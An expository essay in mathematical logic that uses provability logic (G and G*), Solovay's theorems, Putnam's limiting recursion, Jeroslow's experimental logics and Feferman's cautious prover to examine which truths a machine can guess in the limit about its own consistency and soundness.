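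**□□⊥ → □⊥** means "if T proves that it is inconsistent, then it is inconsistent". Its parts that begin with □ are □□⊥ and □⊥. The reflection formula for □□⊥ is □□⊥ → □⊥ itself, so the formula is in G*. It is not in G, because it is false at the lower world of a tree with two worlds, one above the other. □⊥ is true at the upper world, which has nothing above it, so □□⊥ is true at the lower one. But □⊥ is false at the lower world, because ⊥ is false at the upper one.

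**□⊥** means "T is inconsistent". It is in G* exactly when G proves (□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥. At the lower world of the same tree, □⊥ is false, so the premise is true and the conclusion is false. G therefore does not prove the implication, and □⊥ is not in G*.

A formula without letters has a single translation, which is either true or false, so G* contains either the formula or its negation. For a sound T, the test therefore settles the truth of every formula built from only ⊥, □ and the connectives. If a formula has letters, G* may contain neither it nor its negation. For example, □p ∨ □¬p, "T proves or refutes p", is true when p is "0 = 0" and false when p is Con(T), so neither it nor its negation is true under every translation.

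### Printing the gap

A program can go through all formulas in order of length, test whether each is in G and whether it is in G*, and print those in G* but not in G. Marchal describes the result as a decidable set of truths that the machine cannot believe.

The list of truths that T cannot prove is infinite. If A is in G*, then so is ¬□¬A, "T does not refute A", because A and the reflection formula □¬A → ¬A together imply it. G never proves a formula that begins with ¬□, since all such formulas fail at a world with nothing above it. Repeating this step from ¬□⊥ and dropping double negations gives ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on, all of which are in G* but not in G.

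When a printed formula contains letters, T may still prove some of its translations. For example, T proves □p → p when p is "0 = 0". But the program can also print a translation that T does not prove, which it constructs using Solovay's walk through the tree from the failed test for G. If T is sound, every arithmetical sentence the program prints this way is true but unprovable in T.

A machine can therefore produce the whole gap between G and G* that Marchal's claim refers to, not just a hard-coded Con(PA), without any inductive inference. The program examines none of T's theorems, gathers no evidence and never revises its output.

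### What the machine would have to trust

T can prove that a given formula is on the list, because checking this is a finite calculation, but it cannot prove that the list is true of T. For example, ¬□⊥ is on the list, but T does not prove its translation if T is consistent.

However, if A is in G*, G proves that the reflection formulas for A's boxed parts together imply A, and T proves every translation of that implication. So each translation of A follows from T and finitely many reflection sentences. For ¬□¬□⊥, the implication amounts to "if T is consistent, then T does not prove that it is consistent". For □□⊥ → □⊥, the implication is useless because its conditions include the formula itself.

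Accepting the whole list amounts to accepting that T is sound. If T proves a false sentence p, then □p → p is false, so the list contains an error. If T proves only true sentences, all the reflection sentences are true, and so is everything that follows from them and T.

Suppose a sound machine adds every translation of every formula on the list as an axiom. The result is a stronger theory T′, the same as T plus reflection for T. T′ proves Con(T) but not its own consistency sentence, Con(T′). Since T′ is also sound and its proofs can be checked mechanically, Solovay's theorems apply to it too. The same program prints the gap for T′, and its output is the same list of formulas, with □ now meaning "T′ proves" instead of "T proves".

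Letting □ refer to the enlarged theory from the start would not help, because a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent if one of its axioms asserts the theory's own consistency.

### A consistent theory for which the list is wrong

Let U be PA plus the negation of Con(PA), the earlier example of a theory that is unsound but is consistent if PA is. U proves that PA is inconsistent and that U contains all of PA's axioms, so it proves that U is inconsistent.

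When □ means "U proves", □□⊥ is true because U proves □⊥, and □⊥ is false because U is consistent. The formula □□⊥ → □⊥, which is on the list, is therefore false of U.

| Formula | In G? | In G*? | True of U? | True of an inconsistent theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬□⊥ | no | yes | yes | no |
| ¬□¬□⊥ | no | yes | yes | no |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | no | yes | no | yes |
| □⊥ | no | no | no | yes |

Consistency is enough to make the first two formulas true, but not the third. A stronger property that Gödel used, *ω-consistency*, is enough for the third. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves "some number has property F" while refuting "n has property F" for each number n. *Provability Logic* (Church, 2019) shows that an ω-consistent theory proves neither □⊥ nor □□⊥. U proves both, so it is not ω-consistent.

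Solovay's first theorem also fails for U, because U proves □⊥ and G does not. U also proves □A for every A, since it can prove that an inconsistent theory proves everything. The theorem does not apply to U because U proves a false Σ1 sentence, the negation of Con(PA).

The printing program would produce the same list for U as for PA, because neither test uses the theory's axioms. The list therefore gives a machine no evidence about whether it resembles PA or U. A machine needs a reason to think that T is consistent before it accepts Con(T), and a reason to think that T is sound before it accepts the whole list.

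### Adding quantifiers

In G and G*, a letter stands for a whole sentence. A richer language adds the quantifiers "for every x" and "for some x", and formulas such as R(x), which a translation replaces with arithmetical formulas about x. In this language, the order of □ and a quantifier matters. T proves every translation of "if T proves that every x has R, then for every x, T proves that x has R". The converse is false for a consistent T when R(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", because T proves R(x) for each particular x but does not prove that every x has R, which is Con(T).

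Logicians hoped that adding the rules for quantifiers and a few principles like this one to G would yield all the laws that T can prove. Franco Montagna showed in 1984 that the straightforward version of quantified G leaves some out. In 1986 V. A. Vardanyan proved that no mechanical list of axioms could be complete, and Vann McGee did so independently. A formula is a provable law if for every translation there is a proof, which is a Π2 condition. Vardanyan showed that deciding which formulas meet it is as hard as deciding the truth of every Π2 sentence. A program that printed all the provable laws would therefore yield one that printed all true Π2 sentences, and no such program exists. The condition has the same form for G but is decidable in that case.

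The result holds even if the language is restricted to a single symbol R(x) and no □ appears inside another □. Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge extended it to a wide range of theories in 2006. U is an exception, because it proves □A for every A, and ordinary predicate logic plus □⊥ gives all its provable laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Ana de Almeida Borges and Joost Joosten found a decidable fragment of the language that has "and", "for every" and "T does not refute", but no negation. Their result covers the laws that T can prove, not all the true ones.

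The true laws are even harder to describe. Sergei Artemov proved in 1985 that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of quantified formulas whose translations are all true. One proof uses a formula D with symbols for zero, successor, addition and multiplication. D states that these symbols obey a suitable finite list of arithmetical axioms, and that T proves or refutes every basic statement applying them to particular numbers. If T is sound and D is true under some translation, a program can calculate the translated operations by searching for proofs. By a theorem of Stanley Tennenbaum, a structure with computable operations that obeys such axioms must be a copy of the ordinary numbers. So "if D, then F" is a true law exactly when F is a true sentence of arithmetic. An arithmetical definition of the true laws would therefore give one of arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski had shown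 to be impossible.

George Boolos and McGee determined in 1987 exactly how complex the set of true laws is. A program with an oracle that correctly determines whether any arithmetical sentence is true could reject every formula that is not a true law, by searching for a false translation. Even with this oracle, no program could decide in every case whether a formula is a true law.

It follows that no program can list the quantified counterpart of the gap between G and G*, the set of laws that are true but not provable. If arithmetic could define this set, combining that definition with the Π2 definition of the provable laws would define all the true laws, which Artemov's theorem rules out. Since arithmetic can define the output of any program, even a sound machine given the fact that it is sound could not list these laws.

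## Guessing and correcting: how an inductive machine settles on its own consistency

A program that prints the formulas provable in G* but not in G doesn't use T's theorems, so it prints the same list for PA as for U, the consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency. An inductive machine can use T's theorems as evidence.

### A procedure that changes its answer at most once

In *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, Godziszewski describes the procedure in detail. Its input is the code of a theory T, meaning the code of a program that checks T's proofs.

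1. Answer "consistent".
2. Find the next proof in T and add its last line to a list of theorems.
3. If the list contains a contradiction, switch to "inconsistent" and stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

If T is inconsistent, this guesser eventually finds a contradiction and ends with the right answer. If T is consistent, it runs forever, but its answer is right from step 1.

No program that always halts can do the same job. Assuming PA is sound, adding the axiom "P never halts" to PA gives a consistent theory exactly when the program P never halts. If P halts, PA proves that it does, because PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so the new theory is inconsistent. If P never halts, the new axiom is true, so the theory is consistent. A program that always halted and correctly decided whether each theory is consistent could therefore be used to decide whether any program halts. Alan Turing showed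 in 1936 that no program can decide this.

Godziszewski argues that mathematicians already rely on methods whose answer may change once. Someone searching for a proof of p in effect answers "not a theorem" until a proof turns up. If we accept a change from "no" to "yes", he reasons, we should also accept a change from "yes" to "no". The two cases differ, though, because the answer people hope for when searching for a theorem comes with a proof, while the answer "consistent" never does.

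### Which questions a guesser can settle

A program *guesses in the limit* if, for each input, it gives an answer at every stage, changes that answer only finitely often, and ends with the right one. E. M. Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam each published this idea in the same journal issue in March 1965. Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965) relaxes the ordinary notion of a decision procedure by letting the machine change its answer and by not requiring that anyone be able to tell when it has finished.

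Putnam proved that the properties a machine can decide in this way are exactly those that are both Σ2 and Π2. One direction of the proof follows from the definition. The machine settles on "yes" exactly when, after some stage, it always answers "yes", which is a Σ2 condition. Since the machine always settles, this is equivalent to every stage being followed by a later "yes", which is a Π2 condition.

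For the other half, suppose a property is both Σ2 and Π2. Then there are two mechanical tests, A and B, such that:

- the property holds exactly if some number a passes A(a, b) for every b;
- it fails exactly if some number a passes B(a, b) for every b.

The machine lists the claims "A(0, b) for every b", "B(0, b) for every b", "A(1, b) for every b" and so on, and checks them for larger and larger b. At each stage it picks the first claim it has not yet refuted. The list contains a true claim, and every claim before the first true one has a counterexample. Once the machine has found all these counterexamples, it picks the first true claim at every later stage. Logicians call the general result the Limit Lemma, which *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* (2025) credits to Joseph Shoenfield.

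*Turing Projectability* (McCarthy and Shapiro, 1987) describes a machine built for such guesses. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. McCarthy and Shapiro's machine calculates on one tape and keeps its current answer on a second, where it may erase and replace the answer finitely often. They prove that this machine computes exactly the functions that an ordinary machine could compute if it could look up whether any given program halts.

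The lookup is enough to determine the two-tape machine's final answer. At each stage of the machine's run, the lookup shows whether a search for a later change of answer would halt. If it would not, the current answer is final. Conversely, the two-tape machine can reproduce any calculation that uses the lookup. At stage k, it runs the first k steps of the calculation, treating each program as one that never halts unless it has already found that the program halts. The calculation looks up only finitely many programs, so once those that do halt have halted, every reply is correct, and so is the result.

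The machine also needs unlimited scratch space. If it wrote on only a finite amount of tape for each input, it would eventually halt, repeat an earlier configuration or move forever across blank tape. An ordinary program can detect each of these outcomes and determine the final answer. Since no ordinary program can classify every theory as consistent or inconsistent, any method that classifies them all correctly in the limit must keep using more memory on at least some theories.

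### Why no signal marks the final guess

When the machine finds a contradiction, it answers "inconsistent", and the contradiction proves that this answer is final. The answer "consistent" may also be final, but no stage of the search can show that it is. Putnam notes that even after the last change, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

If we knew a stage by which the guess is final, we could trust the guess at that stage, but no program can compute such a stage from the code of every theory T. If one could, another program could run the guesser up to that stage and report its answer. That second program would always halt and always be right about whether T is consistent, which is impossible.

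McCarthy and Shapiro show that a machine can at least guess the deadline, the stage after which the answer stops changing, in the limit. The machine first guesses stage 0, then replaces its guess with the current stage whenever the answer changes. But it has no way to tell when its guess is final.

It can be impossible to compute when a machine will settle on its final answers, even when those answers are trivial. McCarthy and Shapiro construct a machine that monitors another machine's guesses at the values of an uncomputable function. It writes 1 whenever the other machine changes its guess, and 0 otherwise. Its final answer is 0 for every input, but no program can compute when it will have settled.

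A consistent theory T cannot prove that the guesser will never change its answer about T, because T proves that this claim is equivalent to Con(T), which T cannot prove.

Empirical science has the same difficulty. *Computational Epistemology* compares the question whether a computation will run forever with David Hume's question whether bread will always nourish. A single observation could refute either hypothesis, but no finite number could verify it. Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, recommends treating uncomputable formal problems the way many philosophers treat empirical ones, as inquiries that can converge to the truth without any sign that they have reached it. One difference is that future experience with bread lies outside the inquirer's control, while T's code already determines every result of the search, so the guesser only has to keep calculating.

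### Why always answering "yes" is not enough

Settling on the truth about one theory is no achievement. If T is consistent, a program that answers "consistent" to everything also ends with the right answer about T. Every yes-or-no question has a program that is right from the start, either one that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no". This is true even of the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, although nobody knows which of the two programs is right. Any finite list of questions likewise has a program with the right answers built in.

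The guesser eventually settles on the right verdict for every theory. A program that always answers "consistent" is wrong about infinitely many theories, such as PA plus "P never halts" for each program P that does halt. Adding finitely many exceptions by hand would still leave infinitely many errors.

The guesser can also examine the theory its own machine uses. *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality* (Case, 2011) illustrates this with a robot whose transparent front reveals its entire program. The robot stands before a mirror, copies the program onto a board and uses the copy as data. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, any computer program can be rewritten to access its own code, so programs need no mirror. A machine that combines a theorem prover for T with the guesser can therefore find the code of T within its own program and run the guesser on it.

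If PA is consistent, someone who watched only the run on PA could not tell the guesser from the program that always answers "consistent". The two programs differ in what they would do if a contradiction turned up.

### Claims with several boxes

The same approach works for any claim built from statements of the form □A with ordinary connectives. Each □A is the Σ1 sentence "some number codes a T-proof of A". The machine starts by treating each □A as false. When it finds a proof of A, it marks □A as true and recalculates the truth value of the whole claim. Each □A changes value at most once, so the verdict can change no more times than the claim has distinct outermost □A statements.

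Boxes inside A do not count toward the number of changes. To evaluate □□⊥, the machine searches for a T-proof of □⊥ and does not need to determine whether □⊥ is true. It therefore changes its guess about □□⊥ → □⊥ ("if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent") at most twice.

Letters inside a box are also harmless. The machine changes its guess about "If T proves that it proves p, then T proves p" at most twice, even if p is the twin prime conjecture, because the machine only looks for proofs.

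Putnam's second theorem shows that if a machine never needs more than some fixed number k of mind changes on any input, the property it tests for is a Boolean combination of Σ1 conditions such as "the machine changes its mind at least three times, and the third change is to yes".

On PA, the machine starts with the verdicts in the first row of the table below. If PA is sound, the machine never changes them. Even on PA, though, it has to revise some others. For example, it first counts □(⊥ → ⊥), "T proves that an absurdity implies itself", as false, and corrects this when it finds the proof.

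The machine starts with the same verdicts when it runs on U, which is PA plus the negation of Con(PA). Its search eventually finds a U-proof of □⊥, which follows from the added axiom because U contains all of PA's axioms. The machine then marks □□⊥ as true. It has not found a contradiction in U, so it still marks □⊥ as false and changes its verdict on □□⊥ → □⊥ to "false". If PA is consistent, so is U, and this verdict is correct and final.

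| Theory and stage | ¬□⊥ | ¬□¬□⊥ | □□⊥ → □⊥ | □⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA, at every stage | true | true | true | false |
| U, before the proof of □⊥ turns up | true | true | true | false |
| U, afterwards | true | true | false | false |
| An inconsistent theory, in the end | false | false | true | true |

The mechanical list got the third formula wrong for U because G* applies only to sound theories. The guesser gets it right because it checks what U proves. A blind search through all strings would take an enormous amount of time to find even this short argument in fully formal notation, but convergence in the limit allows any finite amount of time.

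Godziszewski concludes that sentences undecidable in theories extending PA "are not algorithmically learnable", which seems to contradict all this, but his proof supports a narrower claim. If PA is consistent, the Π1 sentences that it neither proves nor refutes are all true, and a machine can identify them with one mind change each by assuming that a Π1 sentence is undecided until it finds a proof or refutation. No machine, however, can identify in the limit everything that follows from PA and these sentences together, so the obstacle is in reasoning from the guesses.

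### From consistency to soundness

If T is consistent, every Π1 sentence it proves is true, because T refutes every false one. So a machine that guesses that T is consistent also guesses that every Π1 sentence T proves is true.

Σ1 sentences are harder, because a consistent theory can prove that an example exists when there is none, as U does. Checking □□⊥ → □⊥ detects U, for which it is false, but can miss other such theories. For example, W, which is PA plus the negation of Con(ZFC), passes the check because it does not prove its own inconsistency, but it proves a false Σ1 sentence if ZFC is consistent.

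To see this, suppose W proved its own inconsistency. ZFC could then prove its own consistency by the following argument. If ZFC were inconsistent, all of W's axioms would be true, so W would be sound. Since W proves that it is inconsistent, it would have to be inconsistent, but a sound theory cannot be. So ZFC is consistent. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

A machine can also check the Σ1 theorems directly, by searching for an example of each. For any one Σ1 sentence p, its guesses about the claim "if T proves p, then p" are correct in the limit. It first guesses that the claim is true, switches to false when it finds a proof of p, and switches back if it finds an example. But the general claim "every Σ1 sentence that T proves is true" is Π2. While the machine searches for examples of old theorems, T keeps proving new ones. At any stage some examples may be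 missing, either because the search has not reached them or because they do not exist.

No cleverer method settles the general claim correctly for every theory. Suppose a method M did. Using the technique of Case's robot, we can construct a theory T whose axioms refer to T's own code. They are the axioms of PA and, for each number n, the following Σ1 sentence:

Aₙ: "At some stage after n, M answers 'no' to the question whether every Σ1 theorem of T is true."

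If M settles on "yes" at some stage s, it never answers "no" after that, so Aₛ is false. But Aₛ is an axiom of T, so M should have settled on "no". If M settles on "no", every Aₙ is true. T is then sound if PA is, so M should have settled on "yes".

This argument does not work against the consistency guesser, because a false axiom need not produce a contradiction.

Two nested limits would be enough to determine whether all of T's Σ1 theorems are true. The inner limit fixes x and lets y grow, and the question at each step is whether every Σ1 sentence among T's first x theorems has an example below y. The answer changes at most once, from "no" to "yes". The outer limit then lets x grow, and the final answers from the inner limit change at most once, from "yes" to "no", before settling on the correct one. Schubert (1974) studied procedures with such repeated limits in *Iterated Limiting Recursion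 and the Program Minimization Problem*. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) proved in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* that finitely many limits are enough to compute any function definable in arithmetic. But a running machine has only guesses at the inner limit's final answers, so it cannot carry out the outer limit.

No finite number of repeated limits, starting from a computable function, can correctly decide the full soundness of every theory. If PA is sound, then for every arithmetical sentence p, the theory PA + p is sound exactly if p is true. An arithmetical definition of soundness would therefore give an arithmetical definition of truth, which Tarski proved impossible. This rules out a decision by repeated limits because finitely many of them produce only what arithmetic can define.

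### How much of Marchal's claim survives

Marchal claimed that the gap between G and G* describes truths that an inductive machine can infer but not prove. The examples he gives elsewhere, in the mailing-list message *Re: Lobian Machine* (Marchal, 2005), are all favourable to this claim. They are consistency, "T does not prove that it is inconsistent", "T does not prove that it is consistent" and longer formulas of the same kind. Each states that T does not prove a particular sentence, and for every theory the guesser settles on the right verdict about each after at most one change.

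The claim also holds for other formulas in the gap if every letter is inside a box. Whatever sentences we substitute for the letters, one method reaches the right verdict for every theory. We can read a limit on the number of mind changes directly from the formula.

Reflection, □p → p, has a letter outside a box. When p is Σ1 or Π1, the machine can guess the truth of p along with that of □p. But no method works for all Π2 sentences p. In the theory PA + p, □p is true because p is an axiom, so □p → p is true exactly when p is. A method that judged reflection correctly in all these cases would decide every Π2 sentence in the limit. By Putnam's first theorem, every Π2 property would then also be Σ2, which is false.

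Marchal's claim is correct for consistency and the other claims about what T does and does not prove, but not for reflection in general. Restricting it to sound machines does not change this, because a machine that can assume soundness can print the whole gap without examining a single theorem, so it has nothing to infer. Induction is needed only if the machine might be unsound, and in that case it can infer only part of the gap.

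The literature he cites also concerns a somewhat different task. In Case's model, a learner receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … of an unknown function and, after each one, proposes a program for computing f. It succeeds on a class of functions if, for every function in the class, it eventually settles on a single correct program. For consistency, the natural choice is to let f(n) be 1 if n codes a T-proof of "0 = 1", and 0 otherwise. A machine with T's code already has a program that computes this function, but it lacks the information that the value is always 0. The relevant results therefore concern deciding questions in the limit, not learning functions from samples.

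### Predicting other machines

McCarthy and Shapiro also consider a machine that must predict each term of a sequence from the earlier ones. A method *extrapolates* a sequence if, from some point on, it always predicts the next term correctly. They set no limit on the number of errors before that point. A scientist who tries out laws in order of complexity may fail many times before reaching the right one, and they attribute these failures to the complexity of the world, not to a flaw in the method.

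A two-tape machine can extrapolate every sequence that an ordinary program generates. It searches a list of all programs for the first one that reproduces the known terms and also yields a next term, which becomes the prediction. Some programs never finish, so the machine runs more programs for more steps at each stage and revises its prediction, even without new data, if an earlier program on the list turns out to fit. Every program listed before the first correct one gives a wrong term somewhere or fails to give one. Once the known terms rule out all of these, every final prediction is correct.

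But no two-tape machine can extrapolate every sequence that two-tape machines generate. Let ψ be the final prediction of any such machine, and define a sequence g by

g(0) = 0,
g(n + 1) = ψ(g(0), …, g(n)) + 1.

Each term of g after the first is one more than ψ predicts, so ψ never predicts g correctly. A program able to look up which programs halt could compute ψ, and therefore g. By McCarthy and Shapiro's main theorem, some two-tape machine also generates g. The same construction shows that no ordinary program can extrapolate every sequence that ordinary programs generate.

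The consistency guesser avoids this difficulty because it is applied only to theories whose proofs can be checked mechanically. It can examine the theory T that its own machine uses, but the machine's guesses are not part of T.

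## What happens when the machine reasons from its guesses

The consistency guesser asserts Con(T) until it finds a contradiction in T, but it never uses Con(T) as a premise. People who believe a conjecture also work out what follows from it, and if they find it is false, they drop those consequences too. A machine can do the same, but reasoning from guesses may keep it from ever settling on an answer.

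### Theorems that the machine may withdraw

Jeroslow's *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories* (1975) models such a machine as an *experimental logic*. (A property is Δ⁰₂ if it is both Σ2 and Π2.) An experimental logic is a mechanical test H(t, x, y), which Godziszewski reads as "at time t, the machine accepts y as a justification of the sentence x". The justification may be an ordinary proof, a proof that starts from guesses, or only a convincing example. The machine may reject a justification that it accepted at the previous stage.

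- A sentence is *recurring* if there is no last stage at which the machine accepts some justification of it.
- A sentence is *stable* if, from some stage on, the machine always accepts one and the same justification of it.

Every stable sentence is recurring. The converse can fail, for example if the machine keeps finding new justifications for a sentence as the old ones collapse. Jeroslow counts the recurring sentences as theorems and calls a logic *convergent* if all of them are stable.

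In the simple case of an ordinary theory, the justifications are proofs, and the machine never rejects a proof it has accepted, so the logic is convergent. *Experimental Logics and Π⁰₃ Theories* (Hájek, 1977) leaves out the justifications and records only when the machine accepts each sentence. Hájek describes these logics as models of human reasoning by trial and error, in which people delete some axioms and adopt new ones over time.

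The convergent logics are exactly those whose theorems a machine can guess in the limit. "Recurring" is a Π2 condition, because it has the form "for every stage there is a later one", and "stable" is a Σ2 condition. In a convergent logic the two coincide, so being a theorem is both Σ2 and Π2, and Putnam showed that a machine can guess any such property in the limit. Conversely, any guesser yields a convergent logic if the machine accepts the number 1 as a "justification" of x at each stage where the guess about x is "yes". If the guesses settle on "yes", x is stable, and if they settle on "no", x is not recurring.

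### Jeroslow's incompleteness theorem

Let H be a convergent experimental logic whose theorems are consistent, include those of PA, and are closed under logical consequence. Jeroslow proved that some true Π1 sentence is not a theorem of H.

The proof, which Godziszewski reproduces in a slightly different arrangement, starts from the diagonal lemma. The lemma gives a sentence φ that PA proves equivalent to "φ is not a recurring theorem of H". Now suppose that every true Π1 sentence were a theorem of H.

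If φ is a theorem of H, it is stable, because H is convergent. So for some justification y and stage t, the sentence "at every stage from t on, H accepts y as a justification of φ" is true. This is a Π1 sentence, so by our supposition it is a theorem of H. It implies that φ is recurring, and therefore that φ is false. Both φ and its negation are then theorems of H, which contradicts H's consistency.

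*If φ is not a theorem of H*, it is not recurring, so there is a stage t after which H never accepts anything as a justification of φ. "H accepts nothing as a justification of φ after stage t" is then a true Π1 sentence, so it is a theorem of H. It implies that φ is not recurring, which is equivalent to φ. So φ is a theorem of H after all.

Both cases are impossible, so H must lack some true Π1 sentence. Both cases use deduction, but only the first also uses consistency and convergence. The proof doesn't show how to find the missing sentence, because that sentence mentions the stage t at which the verdict on φ settles, and the proof gives no way to calculate t.

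### One step of deduction is enough

The theorem seems to conflict with a machine's ability to identify the true Π1 sentences in the limit. If the machine can also carry out deductions, why can't it identify the consequences of those sentences too?

The trouble comes from one rule of logic, which lets us infer "some number has property F" from "7 has property F". A Σ2 sentence has the form "some a passes the test A(a, b) for every b". If it is true, "A(n, b) for every b" is true for some particular number n. This is a Π1 sentence, and the Σ2 sentence follows from it in one step by this rule. If PA is sound, no false Σ2 sentence follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences. So a machine that could guess in the limit what follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences could also guess in the limit which Σ2 sentences are true. Every Σ2 property would then also be Π2, which is false.

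A machine might accept any proof whose premises are axioms of PA or Π1 sentences without a known counterexample. Early on, such a machine accepts "no number above 100 is prime" and infers that there is a largest prime. When it finds that 101 is prime, it rejects that proof. But it has not yet refuted "no number above 101 is prime", so it draws the same conclusion from that until it reaches 103, and so on forever. "There is a largest prime" is therefore a recurring sentence of this machine, although PA disproves it and the machine eventually rejects every proof of it.

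This machine's stable sentences are exactly those that follow from PA together with the true Π1 sentences. A proof lasts if and only if all its Π1 premises are true. But no method that settles after finitely many revisions can tell the stable sentences from those that only recur. A programmer could remove this example by making the machine check its guesses against PA's proof that there are infinitely many primes. But by Jeroslow's theorem, no set of such repairs makes the machine convergent while it keeps all the true Π1 sentences and their consequences.

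The difficulty arises only when the machine reasons from infinitely many guesses. Suppose it uses ten Π1 guesses. After some stage it has refuted all the false ones, and its premises stop changing. From then on it only searches for proofs from those premises, as a proving machine does, and its answer about any sentence changes at most once more. So a machine can draw every consequence of Con(PA) and still converge.

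Godziszewski has a result that shows deduction simplifying a set of guesses instead of complicating it. Let X be the set of Π1 sentences that PA + Con(PA) proves and PA does not. No program can list X. To see this, recall U, which is PA plus the negation of Con(PA). U proves no Π1 sentence that PA does not already prove:

1. Suppose U proves a Π1 sentence p. Then PA + ¬p proves Con(PA).
2. Since ¬p is Σ1, PA + ¬p also proves that PA proves ¬p.
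3. From these two facts PA + ¬p infers that PA does not prove p, which means that PA + ¬p is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + ¬p is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves p.

For any Π1 sentence p, PA + Con(PA) proves "Con(PA) or p". PA alone proves it exactly if U proves p, and so exactly if PA proves p. A program that listed X would therefore let us list the Π1 sentences that PA does not prove, which no program can do. But PA together with X has the same theorems as PA + Con(PA), which a program can easily list. Given PA, the single sentence Con(PA) yields all the rest of X. No finite list of true sentences does this for the true Π1 sentences. Godziszewski notes that leaving out those PA already proves makes no difference, since PA still proves them.

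### What the machine can give up

A consistent machine that starts from PA has to give up at least one of the things in the first column.

| What the machine gives up | A machine that does this | The price |
|---|---|---|
| Closure under deduction | Asserts PA's theorems and every Π1 sentence it has not refuted, but does not combine them | It may assert "7 has property F" and never "some number has property F" |
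| Convergence | Accepts every proof from PA's axioms and Π1 sentences it has not refuted | "There is a largest prime" keeps coming back |
| Some Π1 truths | Asserts the theorems of PA + Con(PA) | It never asserts Con(PA + Con(PA)) |

Machines that assign probabilities to sentences face a version of the same choice.

A machine that gives up some Π1 truths can still reach a verdict on every sentence. Suppose it goes through all sentences in order of length, keeping each one that is consistent with PA and the sentences it has kept so far. It can guess the answer to each of these consistency questions in the limit, although revising one guess may force it to reconsider later sentences. Its verdict on each sentence eventually stops changing. The resulting theory is consistent and *complete*, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence, because the machine drops a sentence only if PA and the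 sentences already kept refute it.

Jeroslow's theorem implies that this theory lacks some true Π1 sentence. Since the theory is complete, it contains that sentence's negation, which falsely states that a counterexample exists. The machine therefore accepts a false sentence permanently, and no calculation will ever derive a contradiction from it. Which false sentence it accepts depends on the order in which it processes the sentences.

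In the 1970s, Roberto Magari studied machines that add and drop axioms in roughly this way, which he called *dialectical systems*. In *Trial and Error Mathematics I*, Amidei, Pianigiani, San Mauro and colleagues (2016) extended his model to better match how mathematicians revise their axioms. They proved that the sets of sentences the extended systems produce are still both Σ2 and Π2. Any such system that contains PA, stays consistent and is closed under deduction therefore lacks some true Π1 sentence as well. *Trial and error mathematics* describes another variant that can reach a completion of PA that neither of the other two kinds reaches, but the theorem doesn't depend on how the machine reaches its final verdicts.

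### Feferman's cautious prover

In 1960, Feferman introduced an alternative notion of provability under which PA proves its own consistency. We can think of it as describing a cautious prover. The prover lists PA's axioms in a fixed order, starting with those of Robinson arithmetic, and uses them all until it finds a contradiction. If the first n axioms are enough to derive the contradiction, it drops the nth axiom and all later ones, and withdraws every theorem whose proof needs them. Each contradiction shortens the list, so this can happen only finitely many times. The prover's theorems can change for a while, but the logic is convergent.

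Write △p for "p is a theorem of the cautious prover in the end", or more exactly:

△p: for some n, the first n axioms of PA prove p, and they are consistent.

PA easily proves ¬△⊥, because consistent axioms do not prove "0 = 1". The prover also cannot have two theorems that contradict each other. For example, if one follows from the first 20 axioms and the other from the first 50, both follow from the first 50, which the definition requires to be consistent.

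If PA is consistent, the cautious prover never retreats, and its theorems are exactly those of PA. PA thus proves the consistency of a machine whose output is the same as its own. It does not follow that PA proves Con(PA), because PA cannot prove that the outputs are the same. What it proves is

"the cautious prover proves every theorem of PA if and only if PA is consistent".

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove "0 = 1" and the cautious prover would not. So PA can prove that the cautious prover is safe, but not that it is as strong as PA. To prove the latter, PA would have to prove Con(PA), which it cannot do by Gödel's theorem.

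PA proves ¬△⊥, so △ must violate one of the three conditions in Löb's proof. The condition that corresponds to P1 holds, because if PA proves p, then PA proves △p. A proof of p uses only finitely many axioms, and PA can prove that any particular finite list of its axioms is consistent, using a truth definition of limited complexity as Artemov's selector proof does. P2 holds too, because we can always take the longer of two lists of axioms.

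So P3 must fail. PA does not prove △p → △△p for every p, because △p includes a claim of consistency. Suppose PA were inconsistent and its first 50 axioms were the longest consistent list. Those 50 axioms might prove p, but they could not prove their own consistency, and the prover would have no further axioms to use. PA cannot rule this situation out.

The logicians Albert Visser (1989) and Volodya Shavrukov (1994) used modal logics like G to study the laws that such cautious notions of provability obey. Visser called the provers "Peano's smart children". In a language with both □ and △, △p → □p is a law, since the cautious prover uses only axioms of PA. The formula □p → □△p is also a law, and it expresses P1 as a theorem of PA. But PA cannot prove □p → △p, because substituting ⊥ for p would yield Con(PA).

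### What a revising machine still cannot prove about itself

The cautious prover proves its own consistency, so Gödel's second theorem does not apply unchanged to machines that revise their output. *Incompleteness for Stably Consistent Formal Systems* (Savelyev, 2020) and *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems* (Savelyev, 2022) prove a version that applies to such machines.

Savelyev's machine prints a sentence with a plus when it asserts it and with a minus when it withdraws it. Its *stable output* F consists of the sentences that it marks with a plus at some stage and never afterwards with a minus. Savelyev allows the machine to switch between plus and minus forever on other sentences, so the model includes machines that do not converge on every sentence.

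Every Σ2 set is the stable output of some machine, which answers a question from the 2020 paper. Suppose x belongs to the set exactly if some a passes a test A(x, a, b) for every b. The machine prints x with a plus and, starting with a = 0, tests a against more and more values of b. If a test fails, it prints x with a minus, prints it again with a plus, and moves on to the next a. It does this for all x in parallel. If x belongs to the set, the machine eventually reaches an a that never fails, and x keeps its plus. Otherwise, the machine prints x with a minus infinitely often. The consequences of PA and the true Π1 sentences form a Σ2 set, so they are the stable output of such a machine.

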